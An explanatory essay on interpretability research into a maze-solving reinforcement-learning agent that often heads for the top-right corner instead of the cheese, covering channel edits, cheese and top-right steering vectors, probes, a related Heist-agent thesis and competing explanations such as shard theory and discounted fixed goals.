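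Targets far from the route between the start and the top-right corner were harder to reach. In 100 mazes, with seven of the channels edited, the average score was about 0.9 for squares on that route and less than 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. Part of this drop arises because the mouse tends to follow the route anyway, so squares on or near it score well even without the edit. The researchers allowed for this by dividing each score by the unedited network's score for the same square. The ratio was highest near the route and declined farther away, but it stayed above 1, so the edit helped at every distance.

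The artificial value was the same size wherever the researchers put it. If it attracts the mouse less in some places than in others, the later layers must respond differently to the same signal depending on where it is or what surrounds it. The regressions had shown that cheese far from the corner influences the mouse less. The edits suggest that at least part of this difference arises after the network has located the cheese.

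While working with the agent, Turner got the impression that the mouse was harder to redirect in small mazes, but the average score fell as mazes got larger. These could both be true, because a large maze contains many squares far from the route to the corner, which lower the average even if the mouse is easy to redirect elsewhere.

Moving the real cheese to each square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network must contain cheese-seeking mechanisms besides the eleven channels. That is likely, since they chose the channels by eye, and removing channel 55 had only a slight effect. But the gap between real cheese and the edits doesn't measure how much they missed, because real cheese produces a whole pattern of values in each channel, and a single raised number is a crude imitation of it. The edit also sets a value far outside the channel's normal range,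 so it shows how the network can respond to an extreme value. Resampling uses values the network produces itself, so it is a better guide to what the channels normally do.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team's first successful edit came before any of this and changed all 128 channels at once. They ran the network on a maze with the mouse on its starting square, removed the cheese and ran it again. The difference between the two sets of 32,768 numbers is the cheese vector:

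$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(\text{with cheese, mouse at start}) - A(\text{without cheese, mouse at start}),$$

where *A* stands for the network's values at this layer. If the network had only two values, and they were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). The researchers then subtracted this fixed vector every time the network chose a move in that maze. They had tried the subtraction at every available layer and kept the one where the effect looked most interesting.

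The result is trivial on the starting square, because subtracting the difference from the values with cheese gives exactly the values without cheese, so the mouse must behave as if the cheese were gone. But the researchers never recalculated the vector as the mouse moved. The network computes different values on any other square, and subtracting the old difference might not leave values that later layers can use.

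One reader of Mini and colleagues explained why the subtraction might work anyway. If someone did the same subtraction on the image itself, the difference would be only the cheese's pixels, and subtracting them would erase the cheese wherever the mouse was. The same should be roughly true at later layers where the network is still mostly decoding the picture. By this reasoning, the subtraction should stop working at the layer where the network starts to plan its moves.

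In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving towards the corner rose substantially, and the probability of other moves hardly changed. The probability of the cheese move rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. In the maze where the researchers tried random numbers of a similar size, these made the mouse's moves incoherent, whereas a mouse with the cheese vector subtracted still found its way around.

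Without the cheese signal, the mouse mostly takes the branch towards the corner, so whatever draws it there doesn't depend on the cheese.

### Hidden cheese or less desire for it

Adding the vector made almost no difference to the 5×5 agent. The researchers had first thought that the vector might represent a general motivation to get cheese, which they could reduce by subtracting it. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more.

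Peli suggested that the vector instead represents the presence of cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, and adding it would only repeat what the network has already detected. This explains why only subtraction has an effect, and it leads to two further predictions.

One prediction is that a cheese vector should work in another maze only if the cheese is in the same place there. The vector from the maze with seed 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls but the cheese in the same position. It had no effect in seed 3, where the cheese is elsewhere. The team found that a vector often transferred if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, both horizontally and vertically. If the vector represented a general desire for cheese, its effect should not have depended on the cheese's position.

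The other prediction is that a mouse with the cheese vector subtracted should behave like an ordinary mouse in a maze without cheese. In seeds 0 and 12, the two action maps were practically identical. In seed 7 they were not, and Mini and colleagues describe hiding the cheese as an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does. Some mismatch is unsurprising because the vector comes from a single mouse position. The evidence for both predictions comes from individual mazes the team inspected, so it is less systematic than the 100-maze measurement of how strongly the subtraction affects the mouse.

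The technique also worked on practically every other agent in the series that ever goes out of its way for cheese. Before trying them, Turner had put an 80% probability on it clearly working for at least half of the other 14 training regions. The fixed-corner agent has no cheese-seeking to remove, and the 2×2 agent shows so little that the result is ambiguous. The effect was less clean for the 14×14 agent, possibly because the subtraction was too strong.

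The 6×6 agent doesn't fit Peli's explanation well. In seed 0, adding the cheese vector made that agent seek the cheese more, though it had no effect on the 5×5 agent. A stronger-than-normal cheese signal can therefore sometimes attract an agent more, as the edits to channel 55 also suggest. Hiding the cheese explains the effect of subtracting the vector better than it explains some effects of adding it.

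### Adding a path to the corner

Removing the cheese signal sends the mouse towards the corner indirectly, while the top-right vector directly increases the corner's attraction. The idea for the vector came from Peli's observation that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze's open squares extended closer to the top-right corner of the image.

Turner took an ordinary maze and made a copy with an extra corridor leading to that extreme corner. In both, the mouse was on its starting square and the cheese was in the same place. The top-right vector is the network's values for the maze with the corridor minus its values for the original. (The formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper reverses the two terms and leaves out the cheese in the altered maze, but its appendix gives the same order as Turner.) The corridor seems to be essential, because an open square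 in the corner with no way to reach it didn't produce a working vector.

Turner gave the first attempt a 30% chance of working, and it worked. In seeds 0, 2 and 22, the unedited mouse stopped on the right-hand side without reaching the corner, but it reached the corner when the top-right vector was added. The vector usually had a weaker effect in small mazes, and it had no effect in seed 1, a maze of 3×3 squares. Across the 100 mazes used for the cheese vector, adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to take the corner branch at the decision square.

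In seed 0, adding half the vector had a minor effect, and adding the whole vector had a strong one. Adding five times the vector had little further effect. At ten times, the mouse still moved fairly sensibly, but at twenty times it tended to go down and left. The network can evidently use the added signal only up to a certain strength, beyond which its moves stop making sense.

The vector also worked in other mazes, though its effect varied. The vector from seed 0 sent the mouse to the corner in seed 2, but in seed 28 the mouse tended more to go up and then right. The vector from the 3×3 maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. A 3×3 maze sits in the middle of the image, so the vector may partly encode a place in the image, but this is only a guess from one pair of mazes.

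Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner. In fact, it did almost nothing, so the two vectors have opposite asymmetries:

| Vector | What it represents, on the perceptual account | Already in the maze? | Effect of adding | Effect of subtracting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese vector | Cheese at a certain place | Yes | Almost none | Mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
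| Top-right vector | A path to the extreme top right | No | Mouse goes to the corner more | Almost none |

A commenter on *Maze-solving agents*, the post in which Turner introduced the vector, proposed this perceptual account, in which adding the vector creates the illusion of a path, and subtracting it changes nothing because there is no path to remove. This would explain both asymmetries, and it fits the finding that an unreachable square isn't enough.

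Another commenter doubted this, suggesting that the network might use the presence of a path only to calculate how strongly the top right should attract the mouse. If so, and if the vector represents the strength of the attraction and not just the path, subtracting it should weaken the attraction even in a maze without such a path. The commenter suggested looking for the vector in later layers, which seem more likely to represent attraction than paths. If the asymmetry were weaker there, it would suggest that the network converts path information into attraction somewhere between the earlier and later layers.

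The asymmetry could also have a more mundane cause. The next residual block begins with a function that replaces every negative number with zero. Lowering a value that is already negative therefore doesn't change the calculations in that block, but raising it above zero does. The original values can also bypass the block through a shortcut, so this can't fully explain the asymmetry. The same commenter suggested gradually varying the amount of the vector added and tracking how the next few layers respond, which would show where adding and subtracting start to differ.

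Whichever explanation is right, the two vectors work together. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme corner. They were surprised that the edits didn't interfere with each other, although the appendix says only that they "sometimes" don't. Had the network stored a single number for how much it favours cheese over the corner, both edits would have pushed that number in the same direction, and they would have been hard to tell apart. Instead, subtracting the cheese vector alone leaves the mouse in seed 0 stopping short of the corner, as it does without cheese, and adding the top-right vector takes it the rest of the way. At this layer, then, the information about the cheese and the information that attracts the mouse to the corner are at least partly separate. (Researchers later used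 the same kind of addition and subtraction to steer language models.)

### How far information about the cheese has spread

Each convolutional layer combines only neighbouring values, so information about the cheese has spread across only part of the grid by the layer that the researchers edited. Cheese in the middle of the image can affect a 10×10 patch in each channel, or 100 of the 256 values. Cheese in the top-left corner can affect only 25, because the rest of its patch would fall outside the grid. Five values span about eight maze squares, so each value depends only on what lies within roughly eight squares of it.

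This limit helps explain why the edits are so local. A value in channel 55 far from the cheese can't depend on the cheese, so the cheese vector is zero there, and subtracting it doesn't change that part of the scene. The limit also means that the network has not yet combined the whole maze into one decision. If the mouse and the cheese are in opposite corners of a full-sized maze, no value at this point in the network depends on both.

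The same limit might explain the disputed influence of straight-line distance. Filters pass information across walls as easily as along corridors. If the cheese is two squares away behind a wall, the network can combine the positions of the cheese and the mouse in its early layers, however long the path between them. If the cheese is at the end of a long straight corridor, the network may not be able to do this until later layers. It might therefore respond more readily to cheese that is close in the image than to cheese that is close by path. No experiment on the maze agent has tested this conjecture, and the later layers can in any case combine information from distant parts of the scene.

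*Exploring shard-like behavior* used simple statistical models, called probes, to work out from the network's values whether a maze contained cheese. The probes needed more than 100 values at the first layer tested and more than 50 at the second, but only one at the layer that Mini and colleagues edited. Each value at that layer depends on only part of the image. One was enough because the mazes were 15×15 squares and filled only the middle of the image, so a value near the centre could depend on almost the entire maze. In a full-sized maze, no single value at this layer could detect cheese in every position.

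Distant cheese hardly changed the mouse's moves, but probes could still detect the cheese with 90% accuracy from the network's final output. A failure to register distant cheese therefore doesn't explain why the mouse passes it up.

The author also measured how much adding cheese changed each layer as the mouse moved diagonally away from it. Up to and including the edited layer, the size of the change hardly depended on the mouse's position. From the next block onwards, the change was largest when the mouse was beside the cheese and fell sharply once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. Probes for the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese showed a similar difference between layers. They could predict the distance very accurately from 10,000 values at the edited layer (*R*² = 0.98), while in the next block even a single value was informative.

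These results fit a network that first locates the cheese and then, in later layers, makes the cheese's influence depend on how close the mouse is. They don't show whether straight-line distance or step distance matters, because the mazes had no inner walls and the two rose and fell together. A network that tracked steps could have produced much the same pattern. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network uses the distance, since a probe given 10,000 values that include the positions of both mouse and cheese can compute the distance itself. Changing the apparent distance inside the network, with the inner walls in place, would be a better test.

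### An agent with several targets

Some channels in the maze agent's network track the cheese. A 2026 master's thesis at the University of Cape Town examined whether an agent with several targets would have separate channels for each. It used Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens a lock with each, and then reaches a gem. The Heist agent's network had five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze agent's, and after about 800 million training steps the agent almost always succeeded.

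In one experiment, the agent walked the same route through a T-shaped maze with either one of the three keys or the gem at the end. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average levels. As the agent walked, the levels for each object rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth. This network seemed to encode its current target in how high a shared channel's values were. In the maze agent's network, the location of the high values showed where the cheese was.

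If so, raising or lowering all the values in a layer by the same amount might change the target. The researcher tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any object. The unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, as its training order would suggest. Adding 4.8 to every value in the fourth layer made it take the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key 52% of the time. The agent still navigated well, although it more often collected nothing when the shift was extreme.

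The pattern within the channels offered a partial explanation. Values were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and these values moved towards zero as it collected the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Raising every value therefore makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. It is less clear why lowering the values leads to the red key.

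A more targeted edit supported this account. When the researcher zeroed the values in three arms of the cross, the agent always went to the fourth, even though all the paths remained open. It avoided the edited arms whichever objects were in them, so the edit affected locations rather than particular keys. Zero is within the normal range of these values, unlike many of the settings in the researcher's other experiments or the +5.5 in the maze agent's channel 55, so this result is better evidence of how the network normally works.

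The contrast with the maze agent might come from the number of targets. The maze agent only had to find cheese, so its channels didn't have to distinguish between targets. The Heist agent had to work out which object came next from the current image, because it had no memory of earlier steps. But the two networks also differ in depth and play different games, and most of the Heist results come from a single saved version of one network.

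The corner makes the comparison even harder. It can draw the agent away from the cheese, but it has no fixed appearance, and its place in the image changes with the size of the maze. Mini and colleagues identified channels that track the cheese, but for the corner they have only a vector spread across all 128 channels. It is unknown how the later layers weigh the cheese against the corner, or whether channel 55 holds something like a belief about the cheese or part of a motive to reach it.

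## One goal, two goals or many: explanations of the mixed behaviour

The fixed-corner agent goes to the corner, but the 5×5 agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes heads towards the top right, and sometimes ends up at neither. There are four competing explanations for this mixture. They make different predictions about what influences the mouse's choice and how it behaves along the way.

| Explanation | What should affect the choice | What should happen along the way |
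| --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong goal, the corner | Nothing about the cheese | The mouse gets cheese only if it lies on its route |
| Two goals of fixed value, discounted by steps | The number of steps to the cheese and to the corner | A mouse that sets off for one goal keeps going |
| Several influences whose strength depends on the situation | Any resemblance to rewarded situations, including straight-line closeness | The mouse may turn around as its surroundings change |
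| Movement habits without a goal | The walls and openings around the mouse | The mouse drifts up and to the right and gets stuck where that leads nowhere |

### The corner alone, or habits alone

A single corner goal fits the behaviour of the fixed-corner agent but not the 5×5 agent, which regularly leaves the route to the corner to get cheese. A more complicated single goal might do better, such as "go to the top-right block, then look for cheese." That describes what worked in large training mazes. But in the maze with seed 95,942, the arrows on the action map lead to cheese in the bottom-right corner without first going to the top-right block.

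The mouse might have no destination and just follow a habit such as "go up or right whenever possible". That could explain why it sometimes stops well short of the corner, and a learned direction did turn out to drive the CoinRun agent's moves. But the only path to the top right of these mazes may lead down or left for a while, past dead ends that go up or right, so an agent that gets through unfamiliar mazes must be doing more than following such a habit. Habits also can't easily explain why moving the cheese, or moving one high value inside the network, can draw the mouse to a different part of the maze. At most, a directional habit might explain the pull towards the top right and work alongside something that seeks cheese.

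### Two fixed goals and a discount

When Peli and the other researchers first watched the agent, they wondered whether it had a cheese goal and a corner goal, each with a fixed value that it discounted over time. Let the cheese be worth $V_c$ and lie $d_c$ steps from the mouse, and let the corner be worth $V_k$ and lie $d_k$ steps away. The agent then prefers the cheese when

$$V_c\,\gamma^{d_c} > V_k\,\gamma^{d_k}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d_c - d_k < \frac{\ln(V_c/V_k)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

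At the training discount factor of 0.999, each extra step costs only a tenth of a percent.

| Extra steps to the cheese, compared with the corner | Value lost to discounting | How much more the cheese must be worth to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 22.2% |

Distance can therefore decide the choice only if the two values are almost equal. This holds even if the agent's moves are partly random. Suppose both goals are worth 10 and the agent chooses between them with the S-shaped curve from the regressions. The curve is tuned so that the agent picks the cheese 80% of the time when the cheese is 20 steps nearer than the corner. Distance then has a strong effect, because the agent picks the cheese only about 20% of the time when it is 20 steps farther away. If the cheese is worth 11 instead, the same agent picks it more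 than 99% of the time in both cases.

The agent could value the corner and the cheese almost equally. In training, the corner was always a few steps from the cheese, so a good estimate of the reward still to come would have been almost as high at the corner as at the cheese. The agent might also have learned to discount more steeply than its training algorithm did. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a distance of 20 steps would reduce a goal's value by 64%, so the number of steps to each goal would matter a great deal.

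Neither assumption produces an effect of straight-line distance, because discounting depends only on steps. Yet the best single predictor in the final model is the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner. (The other straight-line factor, from the fork to the cheese, has much weaker support.)

The pair of mazes that Turner and his collaborators published is also hard to reconcile with fixed values. In the first maze, the mouse passes up cheese two steps from its start, so it must value the corner more than the cheese, yet in the second it makes a four-step detour to get cheese. One pair of values can explain both choices only if the difference between the distances to the corner and to the cheese was greater in the second maze. But the mouse reached the fork in the first maze with almost the whole route ahead, and in the second it was already partway along, so the second maze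 would have to be considerably longer or more winding.

One result does favour the idea that the agent has two discounted goals. The researchers set aside the positive coefficient for the fork's distance from the top right as an artefact, but a discounted corner goal would explain it.

### A more elaborate utility function

Peli's write-up offers a way to rescue the idea that the agent maximizes something simple. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and this one has four parts:

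- On every turn, the agent gains value that is inversely related to its distance from the top right.
- Standing on the cheese's square adds a fixed bonus.
- The agent doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode.
- Later gains count for less.

The explanation depends heavily on the third assumption. An agent that knew the cheese ended the episode would lose all future value from the corner by taking it, but without that knowledge it would treat the cheese as a short detour before settling in the corner.

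An invented example shows how this could reproduce the two best-supported effects. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1/(1 + *D*) each turn, where *D* is its straight-line distance to the corner in squares, and ignore discounting. If the cheese is four steps off the route, going there and back takes eight turns, which would have earned the agent 8 in the corner. Near the corner, where *D* is about 4, the agent still earns 1.6 during the detour, so it loses 6.4. Where *D* is about 19, it earns only 0.4 and loses 7.6. If the cheese gave a bonus of 7, the agent would take the first cheese and leave the second. The agent would lose more on a longer detour in either place, so the number of steps matters too.

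This formula has most of its effect close to the corner. Moving the detour from 9 squares away to 19 raises the penalty for it only from 7.2 to 7.6, so explaining a decline in cheese-seeking over longer distances would require a different formula. Under this model, the agent should also never stop partway when it can reach a corner with a higher reward, but the mouse does so in seed 0. Peli was somewhat sceptical that models like this would hold up under detailed calculation but thought they deserved a fair test.

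### Influences that depend on the situation

Turner's team favoured an explanation from shard theory, a set of ideas about how training forms an agent's values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is stronger in situations like those in which it was rewarded. On this view, the 5×5 agent has at least one shard that steers it towards the cheese and another that steers it towards the top right, and its move depends on how strongly the current maze activates each. Peli compares this to a coalition whose members' voting power changes with the context.

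In a reply to a reader of Mini and colleagues' first post, Turner said shard theory claims that agents like this one will have several goals, which different contexts activate. According to the theory, past rewards can help predict which goals form and when each is active, and each goal is made of smaller parts that researchers can manipulate separately. Turner cited channels 55 and 42, which had different effects when the team edited them, and thought the team had found shards. Turner also credited the theory with suggesting the project and its experiments, but had not yet carefully worked out how much of the success was due to it.

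Without its claim about past rewards, the theory would predict nothing, because the strength of each influence could depend on the maze in any way and the theory would fit every possible result. Because training rewarded mostly short approaches to cheese near the corner, the theory predicts that cheese will attract the mouse less the farther it is from either the mouse or the corner. The regression results are broadly consistent with this.

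The theory does less well with the fork's distance from the corner, where the regressions did not support the expected effect. It also doesn't specify how to measure resemblance. Peli's team tried ten distances and kept the three that worked, which partly explains the good fit.

Mini and colleagues argue that the agent's goals depend on context, since features of a maze predict whether it reaches the cheese. That alone doesn't establish their claim, because an agent with two fixed goals would also be predictable from a maze's features. The distances to its goals would differ between mazes. The argument therefore depends on which features predict the agent's behaviour.

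### Whether the mouse's priorities shift

A utility function could also reproduce context-dependent choices if the cheese and the corner had different values in different mazes. Peli accepts this but thinks such a function would look contrived, because the values would depend on an odd mixture of distances. Shards might describe the same behaviour more compactly. The researchers think it is clear that no reasonable utility function describes the agent perfectly, so the disagreement is about which description approximates its behaviour best.

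The two descriptions may not be equivalent if the agent's priorities change within a single maze, which Peli weakly suspects they do. Suppose the corridor to the corner doubles back and passes just behind the cheese, with a wall in between. If straight-line closeness strengthens the cheese's pull, a mouse in that corridor might turn around to get the cheese. Going back to the fork would take it farther from the cheese, so the pull would weaken and the mouse would turn towards the corner again.

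An agent with two fixed, discounted goals would never do this. Each step towards its chosen goal brings that goal closer, and either brings the other goal closer by the same amount or takes the agent farther from it, so the choice that was best before the step is still best after it.

Data from decision squares can't show such reversals because they record only one choice per maze. An agent whose values differ between mazes but stay constant within each one could produce the same statistics as an agent whose priorities change as it moves through a maze. Peli therefore recommends action maps, which show what the policy does at every square.

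Even on an action map, a change of direction isn't always a change of priorities. In seed 89,109, the mouse goes to the cheese only from the squares right beside it. Two fixed goals could produce a similar pattern. The path between the cheese and the corner would have one dividing point, and the arrows would lead to the cheese on one side of it and to the corner on the other.

Arrows that point towards each other at a place with neither cheese nor corner can't come from these two goals. The mouse stops at such a place in seed 0, and its stops in seeds 2 and 22 raise the same problem. Shifting priorities could be the cause, but so could a third target there or the network's failure to work out the rest of the route. Turner's team singled out these mazes, so they don't show how common such stops are. Counting converging arrows across randomly chosen mazes would be a better test than any regression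 on decision squares.

### What forecasters expected

Before releasing the results, TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, described the 5×5 agent's training and asked readers to forecast what the team had found. (TurnTrout is Turner's username.) One question asked them to divide their confidence among three possibilities. The network might plan towards a single objective, have several goals that depend on context, or contain something weirder than either. Another question asked how likely the team was to conclude that the policy combined at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Four readers gave numbers for a single objective:

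| Reader | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder | At least two sub-policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5% | No number | 99% | No number |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% | 85% |

Mini and colleagues mention that forecasters, like them, expected no single misgeneralized goal, and this was true of three of the four. But only one thought several contextual goals was the most likely answer, and two put most of their confidence in something weirder, so the forecasts gave little support to shards. Reader D, who had been studying the Heist agent's network, considered both a single objective and two sub-policies likely. The categories evidently weren't exclusive in practice, since someone can see two sub-policies as parts of one plan.

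The forecasts about behaviour were more specific, and some were good. One reader was 75% confident that, within a normal number of steps, the mouse would reach cheese in the top left or bottom right of very large mazes less than a third of the time. A separate study later found that it hardly ever reached cheese in the bottom right of full-sized mazes. Another reader was 90% confident that the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner mattered, and 70% confident that its straight-line distance from the fork did. The same reader gave only a 35% chance that a fork closer to the corner would favour the cheese, and the regressions found no such effect.

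TurnTrout also asked how often the policy's most likely move would lead to the square where the network's estimate of future reward was highest. An agent that plans towards one objective should usually move to squares it rates highly, so frequent agreement between the two outputs would fit the single-objective explanation. Reader A was 85% confident that they would agree at three-quarters or more of the decision squares, while reader B was only 20% confident. A collection of habits that training had tuned to earn reward could also produce this agreement.

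### Belief or motive

The evidence from inside the network is similarly hard to interpret. Mini and colleagues describe channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their first post asked why it wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about where the cheese is, but need not change the agent's desire for it.

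Peli replied that several channels register the cheese's location and that each seems to start a calculation that favours pursuing the cheese under slightly different conditions. Such a channel would be the first step in a cheese-seeking process as well as a record of where the cheese is. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the network's calculation that attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. By that definition, the agent's motivation also changes if you change where it "thinks" the cheese is. Turner added that any motivation must eventually break down into steps that don't look like motivation.

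The reader accepted this last point but saw a practical difference. In a more capable agent with complicated plans, changing the agent's values might reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, such as petting every cat in the environment, but changing a belief wouldn't. Turner agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't give that kind of control and was more interested in how training builds motivations.

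The experiments on channel 55 mostly fit the reader's interpretation. The mouse often goes where an artificial signal puts the cheese, and it tends to ignore a signal far from the corner, much as it ignores real cheese there. A false belief about where the cheese is would have the same effects. To find something more like a motive, researchers would need to change how much the mouse pursues cheese without changing where the network registers it. Edits to later layers might do this, because the cheese's influence there depends more on how close the mouse is to it.

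Channels that locate the cheese would be useful to an agent with one goal, two fixed goals or many shards, so finding them doesn't settle the dispute about shards. It rules out a policy that ignores cheese, but it doesn't show how the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

### Narrow training or a weak agent

A commenter on Peli's write-up questioned how much anyone could learn from this agent. They suggested that a stronger agent might learn an explicit path-finding method, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes by working outwards from a starting point, and so get the cheese more reliably. They predicted that as agents improved, describing them as choosing actions for their consequences, in pursuit of a goal, would become simpler and more accurate than describing them with shards.

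Turner answered that the agent wasn't weak. It found the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Mini had also trained new networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. Turner thought that networks like this one were poorly suited to explicit search. He argued that agents with shards could still act on predicted consequences without searching for the best way to achieve a single objective fixed across situations.

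The commenter proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment alongside its policy. The commenter and Turner differed less in their forecasts than in their argument. The commenter gave even odds that a DreamerV3 agent trained on the same mazes would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and about a one-in-five chance that it would do so in more than 99%. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. Both thought researchers could probably find a cheese vector in the new agent, but the commenter doubted that most of the behavioural statistics would carry over.

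A test with DreamerV3 would show whether the mixed behaviour persists under a different algorithm, but the result would be harder to explain. DreamerV3 has a memory, which the maze agent lacks, and it learns from imagined experience as well as real episodes. A better score could come from either difference or from a different network design.

The commenter also objected that the mixture came from narrow training, and that even slightly broader training might produce an agent that always sought cheese. One proposal was to let the cheese appear in a second 5×5 block at the bottom right. Another was to scatter 25 possible cheese squares around the maze, the same number as in the original block. Turner expected the mixture to remain after many slight changes, since even the 15×15 agent sometimes went to the corner. But he thought scattered squares had a good chance of producing something closer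 to a general cheese-seeker.

In later experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training stopped producing corner-seekers only when about 10% of the mazes had randomly placed cheese. This supports Turner's doubts about slight changes. It also suggests that the scattered-squares proposal would probably work, because it would put most of the cheese away from the corner.

The second block would be a more revealing test of shard theory, because the rival predictions are about where the mouse goes when it misses the cheese. Turner wasn't sure whether the agent would learn a corner shard for each block, a general tendency to go right, or something else. The first guess was that a mouse that missed the cheese would end up far to the right, at the top or bottom. A theory meant to predict goals from past rewards should eventually let us predict which of these will happen.

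The commenter also argued that the statistics matter only for agents that often miss the cheese, which is an artificial condition for a maze-solver. That limits how far the results generalize, but it doesn't favour one explanation of the 5×5 agent's behaviour over another. Broader training could strengthen a cheese shard, raise the value of a fixed cheese goal, or replace a habit with a goal, and the improved agent would look the same in each case.

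### Orderly preferences in other maze agents

Brown and Young's 108 object-fetching agents offer a much larger sample of learned preferences. Each training object combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single object each. The other 96 trained on one object and then on a second, which was sometimes the same object. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step, so they scored higher by reaching it sooner.

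For the tests, the researchers added a fourth colour and two more shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. A run ended after 200 steps if the agent had reached neither object. Nothing in training had required the agents to rank objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To test for order, Brown and Young fitted a score *s* for each object to each agent's choices, assuming that

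$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Under these scores, an agent that usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C even more reliably. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest, rotating until they had tested every pair. The predictions were 89.7% accurate, excluding near-ties and averaging over nearly 300 agents. That total includes 190 additional agents whose training histories mostly included a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

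The preferences depended on features that the training object shared with others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to other diamonds. Of all the features, the cross shape had the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage.

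Brown and Young's predictive model, which they call latent policy gradients, reproduces these effects without training a network. It represents an agent by ten adjustable numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and calculates an object's value from the features it has. A table of weights, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The model then simulates each training stage by raising the value of the rewarded object towards a fixed target. If *v* is the object's current value and 1/τ is the target, the size of the adjustment is proportional to

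$$\frac{1}{\tau} - v.$$

An object that already has a high value therefore needs little adjustment. The fitted target was about 1.43. In a simplified version where every feature learns equally fast and all values start at zero, training on a red cross splits this total evenly between red and cross. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red has a value of 0.72 when the second stage begins, and only the remaining 0.72 is left to divide:

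| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Red becomes stronger, and the cross gains only half as much as it would have without the earlier training. Brown and Young observed all three effects in real agents. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of animal conditioning, predicts similar effects.

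The full model uses the same 57 settings for all 298 agents. It closed almost 80% of the gap between random guessing and the best possible fit, which uses a separate score for every object and agent. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of two-stage agents far better than chance. A version that ignored everything before the last stage did much worse, so training history matters. A version that treated the stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model, so their order mattered less. Brown and Young used one network design and one algorithm, and trained each agent only once.

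Orderly preferences are only weak evidence against shards, even though one fixed score per object predicts the agents' choices so well. The objects and the agent started in random places, and the scores summarize 100 runs, so any effect of position mostly averages out. The 5×5 agent could pass a similar test, because its 71.4% success rate corresponds exactly to a fixed difference of 0.92 between a score for the cheese and a score for everything else. That number would completely hide the influence of the cheese's location. The 5×5 agent also couldn't fail a test for order with only two options, since an inconsistent ranking needs at least three.

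The persistence of early goals fits the claim that past rewards leave several separate influences, but it doesn't confirm shards either. An agent could instead combine the values of colours and shapes into a single fixed utility function, as Brown and Young's model does at the end of each simulated training history. Competition between a place and an object may also follow different rules from competition between two objects.

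Breaking down the choices by distance would make the experiment more relevant to the cheese agent. An effect of step distance alone wouldn't be evidence for shards. Every step lost the agent points and the discount factor was 0.95, so even an agent with fixed values should often take the nearer object. Evidence for shards would have to come from choices that changed with straight-line distance when the step distances stayed the same, or from agents that turned back partway to an object.
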